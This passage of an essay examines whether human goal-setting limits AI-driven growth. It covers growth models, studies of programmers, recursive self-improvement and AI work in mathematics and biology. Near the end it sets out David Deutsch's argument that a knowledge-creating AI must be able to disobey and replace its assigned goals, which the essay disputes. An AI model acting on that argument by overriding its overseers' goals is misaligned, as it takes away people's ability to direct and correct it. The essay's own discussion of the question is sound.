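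In 2025, Benjamin Jones applied the argument to research. According to Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, he shows that physical experiments, regulatory approval and people's willingness to adopt the results would still limit the pace of innovation even if AI intelligence were unlimited. He also finds that it matters more for AI to help with many tasks than to be superhuman at a few. Suppose a battery project has ten consecutive steps that each take a month. An AI that did five of them instantly would cut the project to five months, while one that did nine of them three times as fast would cut it to four.

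Most of these obstacles have little to do with choosing goals. A sample that must age for six months delays the project no matter who decided to test it. The bottleneck argument applies to any essential input that machines can't supply, so anyone who uses it to show that human goals limit growth must also show that goal-setting is the scarcest input.

The formula also treats ρ as a constant. *GATE* (2025), a growth model of AI automation, makes the same simplification, though its documentation says the real relationship between human and AI work is likely to be more complex and to change over time. For example, a firm that has just bought AI tools may be unable to do much with them until it reorganises, after which the same hour of human direction could produce much more.

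### How much work can one goal direct?

A goal isn't used up the way a raw material is, so a more capable agent can do more useful work from the same goal. If an hour of the battery engineer's direction starts two hours of useful machine work today and 200 hours later, H in the formula rises a hundredfold, although she works no longer than before. With ρ = −3, that raises the ceiling from about 2.2 to about 215.

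Demirer and colleagues build a version of this into their model of software production. Where AI generates the output and a person reviews it, the useful amount is

min(a, φh)

where a is the amount of AI output, h is the human effort spent reviewing it, and φ is how much AI output a unit of effort can cover. If φ is 2, an eight-hour day supports at most 16 hours' worth of useful AI work. If φ is 200, it supports 1,600. In the limit where φ is infinite, nobody needs to review anything.

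The reply is strong if people only have to set the goal, but weaker if they also have to check results and the checking grows with output. For example, the engineer might spend an hour writing an instruction and then three minutes checking each hour of the agent's work.

- For a two-hour job, she spends 1.1 hours in total and gets 1.8 hours of machine work for each hour of her own.
- For a 200-hour job, she spends 11 hours and gets 18.

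Each hour of her time yields ten times as much machine work, not a hundred times. Lengthening the jobs helps less and less because each hour of machine work takes three minutes to check, which limits her to 20 hours of machine work for each hour of her own.

To do better, she has to check less of each hour's work, either by sampling it or by letting software do some of the checking. How well this works depends on the job. She can measure a new cathode's capacity in a short test, however long the agent took to find the material. A 200-hour redesign of the factory's safety system is harder to check because a mistake could be anywhere in it. And if her instruction left something out, a longer job wastes more work before she notices.

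### People move to the work that is left

The table above keeps H fixed, but people who no longer do other work can spend more time on goals. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models this. The name comes from a 1993 paper by Michael Kremer and refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In O-ring models, the quality of each task multiplies the value of all the others, so one badly done task can ruin an otherwise perfect product.

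Suppose an engineer sets goals, runs simulations, analyses data and writes reports. The quality of each task equals the hours she spends on it, and output is the four qualities multiplied together. If she spends two hours on each, output is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. If a machine then takes over the simulations and does them as well as she did, she can divide her eight hours among the other three tasks, and output rises to 2 × 2.67³, or about 38. If the machine takes over every task except setting goals, again at a quality of 2 for each, she can spend all eight hours setting goals, and output reaches 64.

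Output quadruples even though the machine does no task better than the worker did. Gans and Goldfarb call this reallocation of time a "focus" mechanism. They conclude that automating one task changes what a firm would gain by automating the others, so a firm may profit from automating several tasks at once, even if the technology improves gradually. They also conclude that workers' income can rise, because the tasks they still do become more valuable. Common measures of AI's threat to jobs average the risk across tasks, so they will overstate job losses if the tasks are complements.

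This eases the limit on growth but doesn't remove it. The engineer can increase her goal-setting from two hours a day to eight, which multiplies H by four, but she can only do this once. Further gains would have to come from more people setting goals or from making each hour more productive.

Some people may move to harder questions instead. *Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) distinguishes routine knowledge workers, who apply existing knowledge with some uncertainty, from geniuses, who create new knowledge. A genius's costs rise with the distance between a question and the nearest known answer. In the model, scarce geniuses should work mainly on questions at the boundary of a field, not on those halfway between two known answers. This is plausibly because routine workers can already make a reasonable guess between two known points. If the battery company has tested cathodes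 with 40% and 60% nickel, its ordinary engineers can estimate what 50% would do, but they will be much less sure about 95%.

When AI geniuses arrive, human geniuses at first specialise in the questions furthest from existing knowledge, where they have the greatest advantage over AI. In the long run, AI may completely displace routine workers if it becomes nearly as efficient as the human geniuses. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek add that firms may at first leave much of the AI geniuses' ability unused, because managers have designed most workflows so that nobody needs to solve unusual problems, and they are slow to change them.

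*Genius on Demand* is about who should answer which question. It assumes that the questions already exist and that someone can tell how far each one is from current knowledge, so it doesn't establish that people must choose them. The prediction that people move to the frontier depends on AI being weakest there, which may not last.

### When machines can do all the essential work

Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, drops the assumption that some essential work needs people. In *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025), computing power can do every kind of economically valuable work, though some kinds need far more of it than others. For each kind of work, the total is

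X = L + Q/a

where L is the amount that people do, Q is the computing power assigned to it, and a is the computing power needed to match one unit of human work. The total depends on the sum, so people and machines can fully replace each other within each kind of work. Different kinds of work can still be complements, but that no longer creates a ceiling, because more computing power can increase all of them.

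Restrepo divides work into bottleneck work, which is necessary for unhindered growth, and supplementary work, which is not. As computing power expands, the economy automates all the bottleneck work. Some supplementary work may stay with people indefinitely, because the computing power is more valuable elsewhere. Fortune (2026) quotes him as suggesting that much of today's work "may never be automated" for this reason. In his model, people may therefore keep the jobs that matter least for growth, whereas in *Genius on Demand* they move, at least for a while, to the questions that are hardest for AI.

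In the long run, output becomes a weighted sum of computing power and labour. Suppose each contributes 50 at first. If computing power then grows a hundredfold and human work stays the same, computing contributes 5,000 and labour still contributes 50, about 1% of the total. Wages needn't collapse, because an hour of work earns whatever the computing power needed to replace it could have produced elsewhere. If that is $30, the wage is $30. But labour's share of income tends towards zero as everything else grows. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, summarise the result as growth that no longer depends on human labour.

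Restrepo's model removes the human bottleneck by assumption, including in goal-setting. If choosing a research question or checking a design is valuable work, machines in the model can do it. A separate function, F, turns all the kinds of work into what Restrepo's slides call "output or utility". F already includes how much each kind of work is worth, so nobody in the model has to work out what is worth producing. People's wishes could still determine F, just as shoppers' wishes determine what a supermarket stocks, without anyone spending scarce hours on setting goals.

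The growth models show what follows if direction is scarce and machines can't supply it, and what follows if they can. Determining which case is closer to the truth takes evidence, so the models alone don't settle whether human goals limit growth.

### Two studies of programmers

The best field evidence comes from software, where people adopted AI early and their tools record each stage of the work. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. The measure was merged pull requests per engineer. (A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for review, and merging adds it to the product.)

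*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The 564 developers with at least three active months wrote an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

That comparison also reflects everything else that changed at the company. To estimate AI's part, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and adjusted for the trend among colleagues whose AI use didn't change in the same months. Their preferred estimate is a 46% increase in output. A developer's output rose by about 12% on first using AI, and the rest of the gain built up with use. Developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The company also put no limit on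 AI spending, and He and colleagues think a typical firm would gain less.

Human checking did not keep up:

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per reviewer (early 2025 = 1) | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer commented | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

So checking did grow with output, but the company avoided most of the delay by having people check less. Programmers didn't reverse a larger share of merged changes, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality but only weak evidence about slower damage, such as code becoming harder to maintain. Open-source projects may have reduced checking even more. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the merged pull requests people wrote with AI had received no review or comment from anyone else.

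Demirer and colleagues measured how far the extra work gets. They combined public records from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, with Microsoft's data on AI use, for more than 100,000 developers between 2022 and 2026. Because many apparent non-users may use AI privately, they matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. They then estimated the cumulative effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone:

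| Stage of production | Output after adopting all three generations (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by as much as 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues estimate that this pattern fits an elasticity of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. This elasticity corresponds to the ρ = −3 column of the first table, where unlimited machine work raises output about 2.2-fold. The 2.2 figure also depends on the illustrative weight of 0.9, so it isn't a forecast for software or the economy.

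The extra releases may not have been worth much to users either. In four large app marketplaces, new apps became more common, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise, and more of them failed to find even a modest audience. It's unclear from the data whether the additional apps were poor or people need time to discover them.

Neither study isolates goal-setting. He and colleagues measured review directly, but they had no records from the company's system for tracking planned work, so they couldn't see how people chose tasks or whether good ones ran out. Demirer and colleagues inferred the human bottleneck from how the gains shrink between stages. In their model, the shrinkage comes from human effort, which includes review, coordination and design decisions. A fixed release schedule could produce the same pattern. If a team releases its software every three months,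 AI could triple the improvements in each version without increasing the number of releases.

A company could test these explanations by giving some teams a long list of well-specified jobs, giving others extra reviewers, and leaving the rest as they are. If the list raised finished output much more than the reviewers did, goal-setting would be the tighter limit. From the evidence so far, review looks like at least part of the problem. A shortage of goals is also possible, but nobody has measured it.

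### AI that improves AI

In their 2017 paper, Aghion and his co-authors also derived conditions under which automation would make growth accelerate. AI research is an obvious place to look for these conditions, because better AI could help produce still better AI. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether this feedback is strong enough to sustain an acceleration without growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or the computing power used for training.

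In their model, researchers find more efficient algorithms, which means that a model needs less computing power in training to reach a given level of ability. The same computing power then produces a more capable model, and that model helps to find further improvements. The feedback sustains an acceleration if

(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

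Each term is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. The return to research is the percentage by which efficiency grows when research effort grows by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, which makes this term 1.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' results on many benchmarks into one score. From past models, they estimate the last term at 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. The middle term must therefore be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point must make AI research at least about 15% more productive.

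The available evidence suggests less than that. Between early 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. The company's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. That is about 9% per point, assuming Claude gave them no productivity gain at the start, and it makes the product of the three terms roughly 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. But they also think the gain per point has been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

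The comparison between 9% and 15% is sensitive to its assumptions. If algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year, as one cited estimate suggests, instead of threefold, and everything else stays the same, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%. The loop would then already sustain itself. But research effort may also have grown faster than assumed, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

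*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that progress can be rapid even below the threshold for self-amplification, for instance when research is very productive to begin with. A system can also become self-amplifying before anyone sees progress speed up. If organisations share their improvements, the field as a whole can pass the threshold even when no single laboratory does.

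Bottlenecks also apply inside the loop. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's computing needs to zero, total efficiency would at most double. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, in which AI quickly improves the parts of training where results are easy to verify, and progress then slows until the other parts improve. Research could also run short of data, computing power for experiments, or people with the "taste" to tell which ideas are worth trying. Taste is the closest thing in their account to goal-setting, and they leave modelling it to future work.

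Even a self-sustaining acceleration might not reach the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. A goal such as "reach the same score with less computing power" is easy to state and check, so AI could become very good at pursuing it while improving much more slowly at running a hospital. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, with fast progress in areas like software and mathematics and slower progress in messier fields.

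Revenue from useful AI can pay for more computing power, but people can interrupt that process without setting any AI system's goals. In the first three months of 2026, for example, local opposition in the United States led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects.

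## Can AI make discoveries on problems that people choose?

AI would add far more to growth if it could make discoveries than if it only did familiar work more cheaply. In *Theory Is All You Need* (2024), the management scholars Felin and Holweg argue that a language model "is not able to generate new knowledge or solve new problems". The model learns from what people have already written, so they expect its answers to reflect roughly what people already know. People, by contrast, can form a theory that the data don't yet support and then look for data that would support it.

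### The evidence against flight

Felin and Holweg's main example is powered flight. Around 1900, the evidence seemed to show that people would never manage it. The scientist Joseph LeConte had pointed out that no bird heavier than 50 pounds could fly. The physicist Lord Kelvin called heavier-than-air flying machines impossible. The German pioneer Otto Lilienthal had died trying to fly in 1896. Samuel Langley's attempt failed nine weeks before the Wright brothers succeeded in 1903. The New York Times estimated that powered flight would take another one to ten million years.

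Felin and Holweg argue that anyone who matched their beliefs to this evidence should have given up. But Wilbur Wright wrote in 1900 that he was "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible". That belief led him and his brother to ask why earlier machines had failed and to divide the problem into lift, propulsion and steering. To study lift, they built a wind tunnel, tested wings of different shapes, and found that some of Lilienthal's figures were too high. Felin and Holweg call the gap between a belief and the existing evidence a "data-belief asymmetry", and they think new knowledge depends on such gaps. They admit that they picked a favourable example, and that it is hard to tell in advance whether a belief is ahead of its time or a delusion.

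Felin and Holweg also compare how machines and children learn language. A language model from early 2024 learned from about 13 trillion tokens, while a child hears perhaps 36.5 million words in her first five years. They infer that the child must already have an ability to theorise. The comparison shows that people need far less data, but a system that needs more data to learn could still make discoveries once it has learned.

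The flight example is weaker than it looks, because the Wrights relied heavily on past data. They asked the Smithsonian for records of earlier attempts, studied Lilienthal's results and watched how birds position their wings in a turn. Felin and Holweg themselves say that the brothers became more confident as they studied. The Wrights seem to have given more weight to evidence about how wings work than to the number of failures. A careful statistician could have done the same, because the crashes of earlier gliders are much weaker evidence about an untested wing than about those gliders.

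People also don't have to believe in an idea to test it. Suppose the brothers had given flight only a 5% chance, valued success at $100,000 and could run a good test for $1,000. The test would be worth 0.05 × $100,000 − $1,000 = $4,000 on average, so they should run it even though they expect it to fail. Their reason would be the value they placed on success, which the prediction-machine economists would call judgment. Felin and Holweg measure the strength of a belief by how ready someone is to act on it, so by their measure the brothers would look like firm believers. An AI system could likewise keep its probabilities in line with the evidence and still pursue unlikely ideas, as long as someone had told it what success was worth.

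### Learning from new data

A model trained on old data can also propose experiments that produce new data. In *Claude accelerates protein design*, Anthropic's researchers chose 15 target proteins and asked Claude to design binders, which are small proteins that latch on to a target. Two outside firms then made and tested the designs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. More than 20% of the designs worked, compared with the 10–15% that Anthropic considers typical, although the rate for individual targets ranged from zero to 90%.

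No journal has reviewed this study, and most of the targets were standard ones with plenty of published work to learn from. But nobody could have measured those binders before Claude designed them. The results can also guide the next round of designs, much as the Wrights used their wind tunnel results to design their next wing.

AI has also contributed to a result that contradicted what experts assumed. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) describes a preprint by OpenAI and physicists at several universities about gluons, the particles that hold quarks together. Physicists had long assumed that a quantity describing how gluons scatter was zero in the simplest calculations. The preprint shows that it isn't always zero. GPT-5.2 proposed a formula for the quantity, and an internal OpenAI model proved it. The people involved may have doubted the assumption before the models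 did, so this is weaker evidence that a model can form a contrarian theory by itself.

Felin and Holweg are more convincing about how hard it is to know which data matter. LeConte and the Wrights both studied birds, but LeConte focused on weight while the Wrights focused on wings. A model trained on what experts wrote up to 1900 might well have repeated their verdict that a flying machine was impossible. Researchers could test this by training a model only on text from before 1903 and asking it how to build one. If it suggested testing wings in a wind tunnel, it would have done much of what Felin and Holweg think requires a human theory.

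### Sixty-eight open problems

Mathematics offers a more direct test of whether AI can solve new problems. If a problem is truly open, the model can't have read the solution. If the proof is written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a small program called the kernel can check it, and any persuasive text accompanying the proof doesn't affect the result.

Many of the problems researchers use to test this come from the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. He sent problems to colleagues around the world, often with prize money attached (Quanta Magazine, 2026). It isn't always obvious which of them are still open. In October 2025, an OpenAI vice president claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The model had actually found solutions in published papers that Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who keeps the main list of these problems, hadn't known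 about.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) sets a stricter test. From 652 problems on the list that were open in August 2026, Bloom chose 68 that seemed especially hard and interesting. Each had to be a problem whose solution, if found by a person, would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Each model gets one attempt at each problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours. It has no internet access, but it can search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. To succeed, it must write a complete proof or disproof in Lean.

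The researchers tested five models, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. That score is low, but it shows that a language model can solve new problems. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the test, reports in *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that the latest published training cutoff of any model it has evaluated was June 2026, before anyone had solved any of these problems.

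The 3% also reflects the constraints of one try on a $300 budget more than the limits of AI. By 29 October, Epoch AI had counted solutions to 17 of the 68 problems, including many from a single OpenAI release that month. OpenAI used an unreleased model and wasn't bound by Epoch AI's limits, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

Some of AI's successful proofs look like combinations of earlier work. In August, OpenAI announced ten results by Astra in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly, although OpenAI had initially said that the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. This partly supports Felin and Holweg's view that AI looks backward. But mathematicians also build proofs from one another's ideas,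 and a new combination that settles an open question is still new knowledge. The missing citations make the work look more original than it is, but they don't make the proofs wrong.

### What has anyone checked in the 722 manuscripts?

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published a much larger batch of 722 manuscripts, written by an unreleased model and grouped into 372 families of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results that OpenAI judged significant enough. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI says that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* lists exceptions, including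 the work on the Riemann zeta function, which people also edited for readability.

One claimed result concerns multiplying square matrices, which are tables of numbers with n rows and n columns. Computers spend much of their time on this, especially when they run AI models. The number of steps grows roughly as n^ω, and mathematicians are looking for the smallest possible ω. Zvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, quotes the mathematician Steven Strogatz as saying that OpenAI's release lowers the best known value from about 2.37 to 2.25. Doubling n would then multiply the number of steps by about 4.8 instead of 5.2. Nobody has yet found a case where the new method is faster in practice, so for now the result matters mainly to mathematicians.

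Checking has gone less quickly than publication:

- About 42% of the main results have a Lean version, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports. If each family has one main result, roughly 156 have such a check and 216 depend on human readers.
- On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because one proof contained a sign error, which left 719. It revised another 14. According to Zvi, the three came from the group without Lean proofs.
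- The independent mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the release have not endorsed the findings, although Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* described the results as confirmed by them.

Zvi argues in his post that checking must already be fairly good, because plenty of mathematicians would love to find a mistake. This is reasonable for famous problems, but less reassuring for a result in an obscure field, where a 60-page paper might wait a year for its first careful reader.

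Checking a proof, however thoroughly, doesn't show how the model found it. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American, in remarks that Engadget repeats, that people should treat claims that the model solved problems with one prompt as unverified until OpenAI releases it and others can repeat the work. If staff tried twenty prompts or gave the model a useful hint, the proof would be just as correct, but the model would have done less of the work alone.

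A Lean check can also leave out the argument that mathematicians most want to understand. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow, with a paper and a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the two don't match. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The computer therefore hasn't checked the paper's argument, which mathematicians would read to learn why the theorem is true.

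The Navier–Stokes work also shows that people can supply a hopeful belief as well as a problem statement. By OpenAI's account, the company began on 1 September after hearing a rumour that it took to mean two other researchers had a solution. It finished the Lean check on 6 September, after its agents had exchanged 2.7 million messages about the problem. OpenAI then learned that the two researchers had solved a related problem about a different set of fluid equations. The company had committed a huge amount of computing to a famous problem partly because it wrongly believed someone had already solved it. This fits the pattern Felin and Holweg describe, though here people supplied the belief and the agents did the mathematics.

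On 26 October, OpenAI also claimed that a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory "exists", meaning that it has a sound mathematical basis. The theory underlies much of particle physics, and mathematicians had stated the problem long before. A committee of five physicists is holding back the 1,147-page proof until they are convinced that it is correct, so outsiders can't yet tell whether the model solved the problem.

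### A search for interesting enzymes

In laboratory science, people often start with a less exact question. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had found an unusual biological system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system includes a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. A repeating DNA pattern near the gene for this enzyme resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists use to edit genes. Anthropic named the system ART and said its scientists had given only "high-level direction".

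The work went through several steps, which Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* and NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* describe:

1. Anthropic's scientists chose the type of enzyme and a large DNA database. They asked Claude to look for "interesting new examples".
2. About 950 agents searched more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases in 21 hours. They picked out 3,500 and narrowed these down to the 20 most promising.
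3. One agent noticed the repeating pattern next to one of the enzyme genes.
4. People carried out the laboratory experiments.

Anthropic says that an experienced scientist could take weeks or months to do this sort of analysis. But the scientists haven't established what ART does, and no journal has reviewed the work. Aaron Engelhart, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, called the results interesting but preliminary and said they don't demonstrate gene editing. Other researchers had already identified the enzyme, as Anthropic acknowledges, so its claim is only about the pattern and the system around the enzyme.

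Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputes even that. He told the New York Times, in an article that The Irish Times ran as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), that his group had studied the same system for four years and identified its main parts more than a year ago. The group hasn't published this work, but it has used Claude for the past three years to write code and draft manuscripts, and Mestre says it shared key findings with Claude in the process. He worries that Anthropic used them to train later models. Anthropic replied that it doesn't train Claude on user transcripts and that its biologists can't read them. No evidence has emerged that the group's work reached the agents.

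If Anthropic is right, Mestre's claim makes the discovery less new but more likely to be real, since two groups found the same thing separately. The agents would also have shown that they can spot something specialists consider worth years of study. If information did leak, the search is much weaker evidence of what AI can discover. An independent auditor could look for the group's findings in the training data. Anthropic could also repeat the search with a model trained before the group made its discovery. If the older model also found ART, leaked information wasn't necessary, although a failure might only mean that the older model was less capable.

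The division of labour is clearer in a peer-reviewed study from 2025, *AI-Assisted Drug Re-Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*. Guan and colleagues wanted treatments for fibrosis, a scarring of the liver. They asked Google's AI co-scientist, a group of language-model agents that propose and criticise hypotheses, which of the proteins that control gene activity might be good drug targets. The system suggested three kinds. The researchers then tested drugs against them on small pieces of human liver tissue grown in the laboratory, and drugs against two of the kinds reduced the scarring. This confirmed part of the AI's hypothesis in laboratory tissue, but not yet in patients.

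### When the authors reject the answer

Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested broader research tasks in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers on AI. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same result.

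Two cases can't establish a general rule, and authors who have spent months on their own answer may be hard to please. But they are also the most likely to notice a missing experiment or an overstated conclusion. The agents could tell immediately whether their code ran, but code that runs doesn't show that a study answers its question.

Anthropic gave its automated alignment researchers, agents that do research on making AI safer, the narrower job of mitigating ten specific failures. With a goal like this, an agent can measure how often a model fails, try a remedy and measure again. The measurement can still mislead if the remedy works only on the test cases, so someone needs to try the remedy on cases the agent has never seen.

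### Clear goals or easy checks?

| Case | Who chose the problem | Who chose the method | Who checked the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős test | Bloom | The model | Lean |
| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | OpenAI | Mostly the model | Lean for about 42% of main results, and human readers for the rest |
| Protein binders | Anthropic's researchers | Claude, following a detailed prompt | Two outside firms |
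| Enzyme search | Anthropic's scientists chose the enzyme family, and agents chose the candidates | Agents for the search, people for the experiments | Anthropic's scientists, with the function still unknown |
| Liver fibrosis | Guan and colleagues | The AI proposed targets, and people chose the tests | Guan and colleagues by experiment, then journal reviewers |
| Unpublished AI research | The papers' authors | Agents | The same authors, who rejected both results |

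People chose the overall problem in every row, including the one where the agents failed, so a human goal isn't enough for success. The cases with the best results had both a clear goal and a fairly easy way to check the results. The two are hard to separate in mathematics, because a Lean statement is both an exact goal and the standard the computer uses to check the proof.

The less tidy cases suggest that being able to check results matters more than having a precise goal. Anthropic's request for "interesting" enzymes was vague, yet it produced a promising lead, partly because people only had to look closely at a short list. The Yang–Mills problem has a much more precise goal, but nobody outside the committee can count the proof as a success until experts have worked through it. In a discussion that OpenAI hosted, the mathematician Terence Tao and OpenAI's Mark Chen also thought that AI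 could help most where results can be verified reliably, while frontier research still needed people to set goals carefully.

Easy checking helps because failed attempts then take little effort to rule out. If one protein design in five works, a laboratory can expect to find a binder after testing about five. OpenAI's 372 families came from about 4,000 problems, roughly one for every 11. If every attempt had produced a convincing paper and only one in 11 had been right, a mathematician who needed a week to check each paper would have spent 11 weeks on every correct result. Lean removes most of that work. It also helps during training because, according to TechSpot, a clear pass or fail lets a model learn from repeated attempts.

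Checking also affects which successes people hear about. OpenAI chose what to publish from 4,000 attempts, while Kirgis and colleagues reported both of their cases, so the gap between mathematics and open-ended research may be smaller than it looks in the table. The Erdős test is fairer because Bloom fixed the list of problems in advance and every failure counts. The best model solved 3% of the problems within the budget.

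A company could separate the two explanations by giving agents goals that are equally clear but take different amounts of time to check. The battery engineer could ask one group of agents for a cathode that stores 10% more energy on its first charge, which a laboratory can measure in a day, and another group for one that keeps 80% of its capacity after ten years of normal use. If the agents did about as well on both, a clear goal would probably be enough. If they did much worse on the second, a short test that reliably predicts ageing would help the company more than a better-worded instruction.

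## Can AI choose worthwhile research problems itself?

In every project described so far, people chose the research problem and AI looked for an answer. An AI that could also choose good problems might make discoveries that nobody had thought to look for. Some researchers argue that a fixed goal, even a good one, can hinder discovery.

### A maze where aiming for the exit fails

*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) tested this idea on simulated robots in a maze. A small neural network steered each robot, using sensors that detected nearby walls and the direction of the exit. An evolutionary algorithm tested many networks, made altered copies of the highest-scoring ones, and repeated this until a robot got out or 250,000 networks had been tested.

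In one version, a robot scored more the closer it finished to the exit. In the other, called novelty search, it scored more for finishing somewhere new:

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

Here x is the robot's final position, and μᵢ is the i-th nearest final position among other robots, including unusual ones from earlier in the search. The score is the average distance from x to the k nearest positions.

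Suppose one robot gets stuck in a dead end 10 units from the exit, and the three nearest robots finished 1, 2 and 3 units away from it. Another robot turns back and finishes 60 units from the exit, where its nearest neighbours are 20, 30 and 40 units away. The first algorithm prefers the robot in the dead end. Novelty search gives that robot a score of 2 and the other 30, so it keeps the one that turned back, which may be on the only route out. (The experiment used squared distances, but the principle is the same.)

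| What the algorithm rewarded | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved | Hard maze solved with two outer walls removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the exit | 40 of 40 runs | 3 of 40 | 2 of 100 |
| New final positions | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 5 of 100 |
| Nothing (random selection) | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 | – |

Even on the medium maze, novelty search needed about a third as many tests as the algorithm that rewarded closeness to the goal. On the hard maze, rewarding closeness worked no better than choosing robots at random.

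### From mazes to science

The maze result is stronger evidence against a bad measure of progress than against having a goal. Straight-line distance to the exit is misleading in a maze full of dead ends, but the length of the remaining route would have been a good guide. Novelty search also still used the goal in one way, to check whether each robot had reached the exit.

But scientists rarely know how far they are from their goal. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues that the more ambitious an objective is, the less useful it is to measure a search's distance from it. In a 2015 book, Stanley and Lehman gave the example of vacuum tubes, which made early electronic computers possible although their inventors weren't trying to build a computer. The example is fair, but people remember the side projects that proved useful and forget the many others.

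Lehman and Stanley also had to decide what counted as new. They compared only final positions, and the outer walls kept the number of different positions small. When they removed two of the walls, a robot could score well by wandering off in a slightly different direction from earlier robots, and novelty search nearly always failed. Chemistry is more like the maze without those walls, because a laboratory could make new compounds forever without getting closer to a better battery.

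A search for novelty needs a way to tell which new things are worth pursuing. On Picbreeder, a website from Stanley's research group, visitors made that judgement by breeding pictures, repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. One line of pictures ended in a recognisable skull. The researchers then made the skull a target and had an algorithm select pictures for their similarity to it. The results were still terrible after 30,000 generations, because the pictures that had led to the skull didn't look like skulls. Visitors had found them interesting for other reasons.

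### Must a mind be free to choose its problems?

The physicist David Deutsch argues that a mind needs freedom to create knowledge. In his view, people create knowledge by guessing at explanations and then criticising the guesses. Nobody can specify the result in advance, because that would require already having the knowledge. People may also criticise the original question, which often turns out to be the wrong one. A mind that couldn't question its goal therefore couldn't have some of the thoughts that lead to discoveries. Deutsch concludes that an artificial mind that creates knowledge must be able to disobey, and that forcing it to keep a fixed goal would be like enslaving a person.

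Scientists often make discoveries while working on problems that someone else set. William Sealy Gosset worked for the Guinness brewery, which wanted better beer. He found a statistical problem within that goal, how to judge barley from small samples, and developed what became Student's t-test to solve it. Lehman and Stanley used the test a century later to compare their robots.

Deutsch could answer that Gosset was free to rethink the problem, and to leave. The freedom to rethink it does seem important, since he would not have invented the test if Guinness had confined him to routine work on barley. But his example suggests that a researcher needs to be free to choose sub-problems and object to the assignment, not necessarily to replace it. An AI system could tell the battery engineer that she is asking the wrong question and still leave the decision to her. Deutsch's argument shows why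 criticising a goal is valuable, but it doesn't establish that the critic must also have the power to change it.

### Defining open-ended search

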